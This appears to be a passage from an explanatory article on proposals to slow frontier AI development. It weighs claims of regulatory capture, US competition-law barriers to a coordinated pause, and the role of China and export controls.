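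The companies that call for a slowdown could gain from one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his September essay. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to protect themselves from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, suggests that investors would see a clearer path to profit if the companies spent less on racing, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

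The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. He thinks business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. UA.News reports both sides of the dispute.

A slowdown can reduce risk even if it benefits its leaders. It may last longer if they benefit, because they would have less reason to break it. It matters more whether the rules burden smaller competitors that add little danger. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but leaves it to a regulator to decide where that begins. Exempting smaller developers would do little to weaken a limit on the speed of development, since a company far behind does not advance the frontier. But it could undermine rules against misuse, because a model several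 months behind may still be capable enough to help an attacker.

### Competition law

An agreement between rival developers to delay better products would slow the frontier most directly, but it is also the kind most likely to be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might regard such a pact as a cartel. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

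Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

The risk depends on which safety measure the companies coordinate on. Companies can share a testing method or publish safety research and still compete on their products, but an agreement on when to train their next models is meant to stop them competing on speed. A company that delays its own training without consulting anyone avoids the risk, but it gains no more time than its lead over the next developer. A law that set the same limit for everyone would also avoid the risk, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement.

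### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) in June that computing resources, private data centres and research on algorithms are far harder to track around the world than nuclear facilities. A country that ignored the pause could therefore take the lead before anyone noticed.

Amodei proposes seeking a safety agreement with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The controls make it easier to slow down without China, because a rival that can move only half as fast needs twice as long to catch up. But they may also make an agreement harder to reach, since they give China a reason to see the plan as a way of keeping it behind. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which does not require either to slow down.

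Zvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. A follower may progress more easily than the leader because it can learn from the leader's published research and finished models. If Chinese developers depend heavily on that help, their progress would slow as they approached a paused frontier, and the pause could gain more time than their current lag implies.
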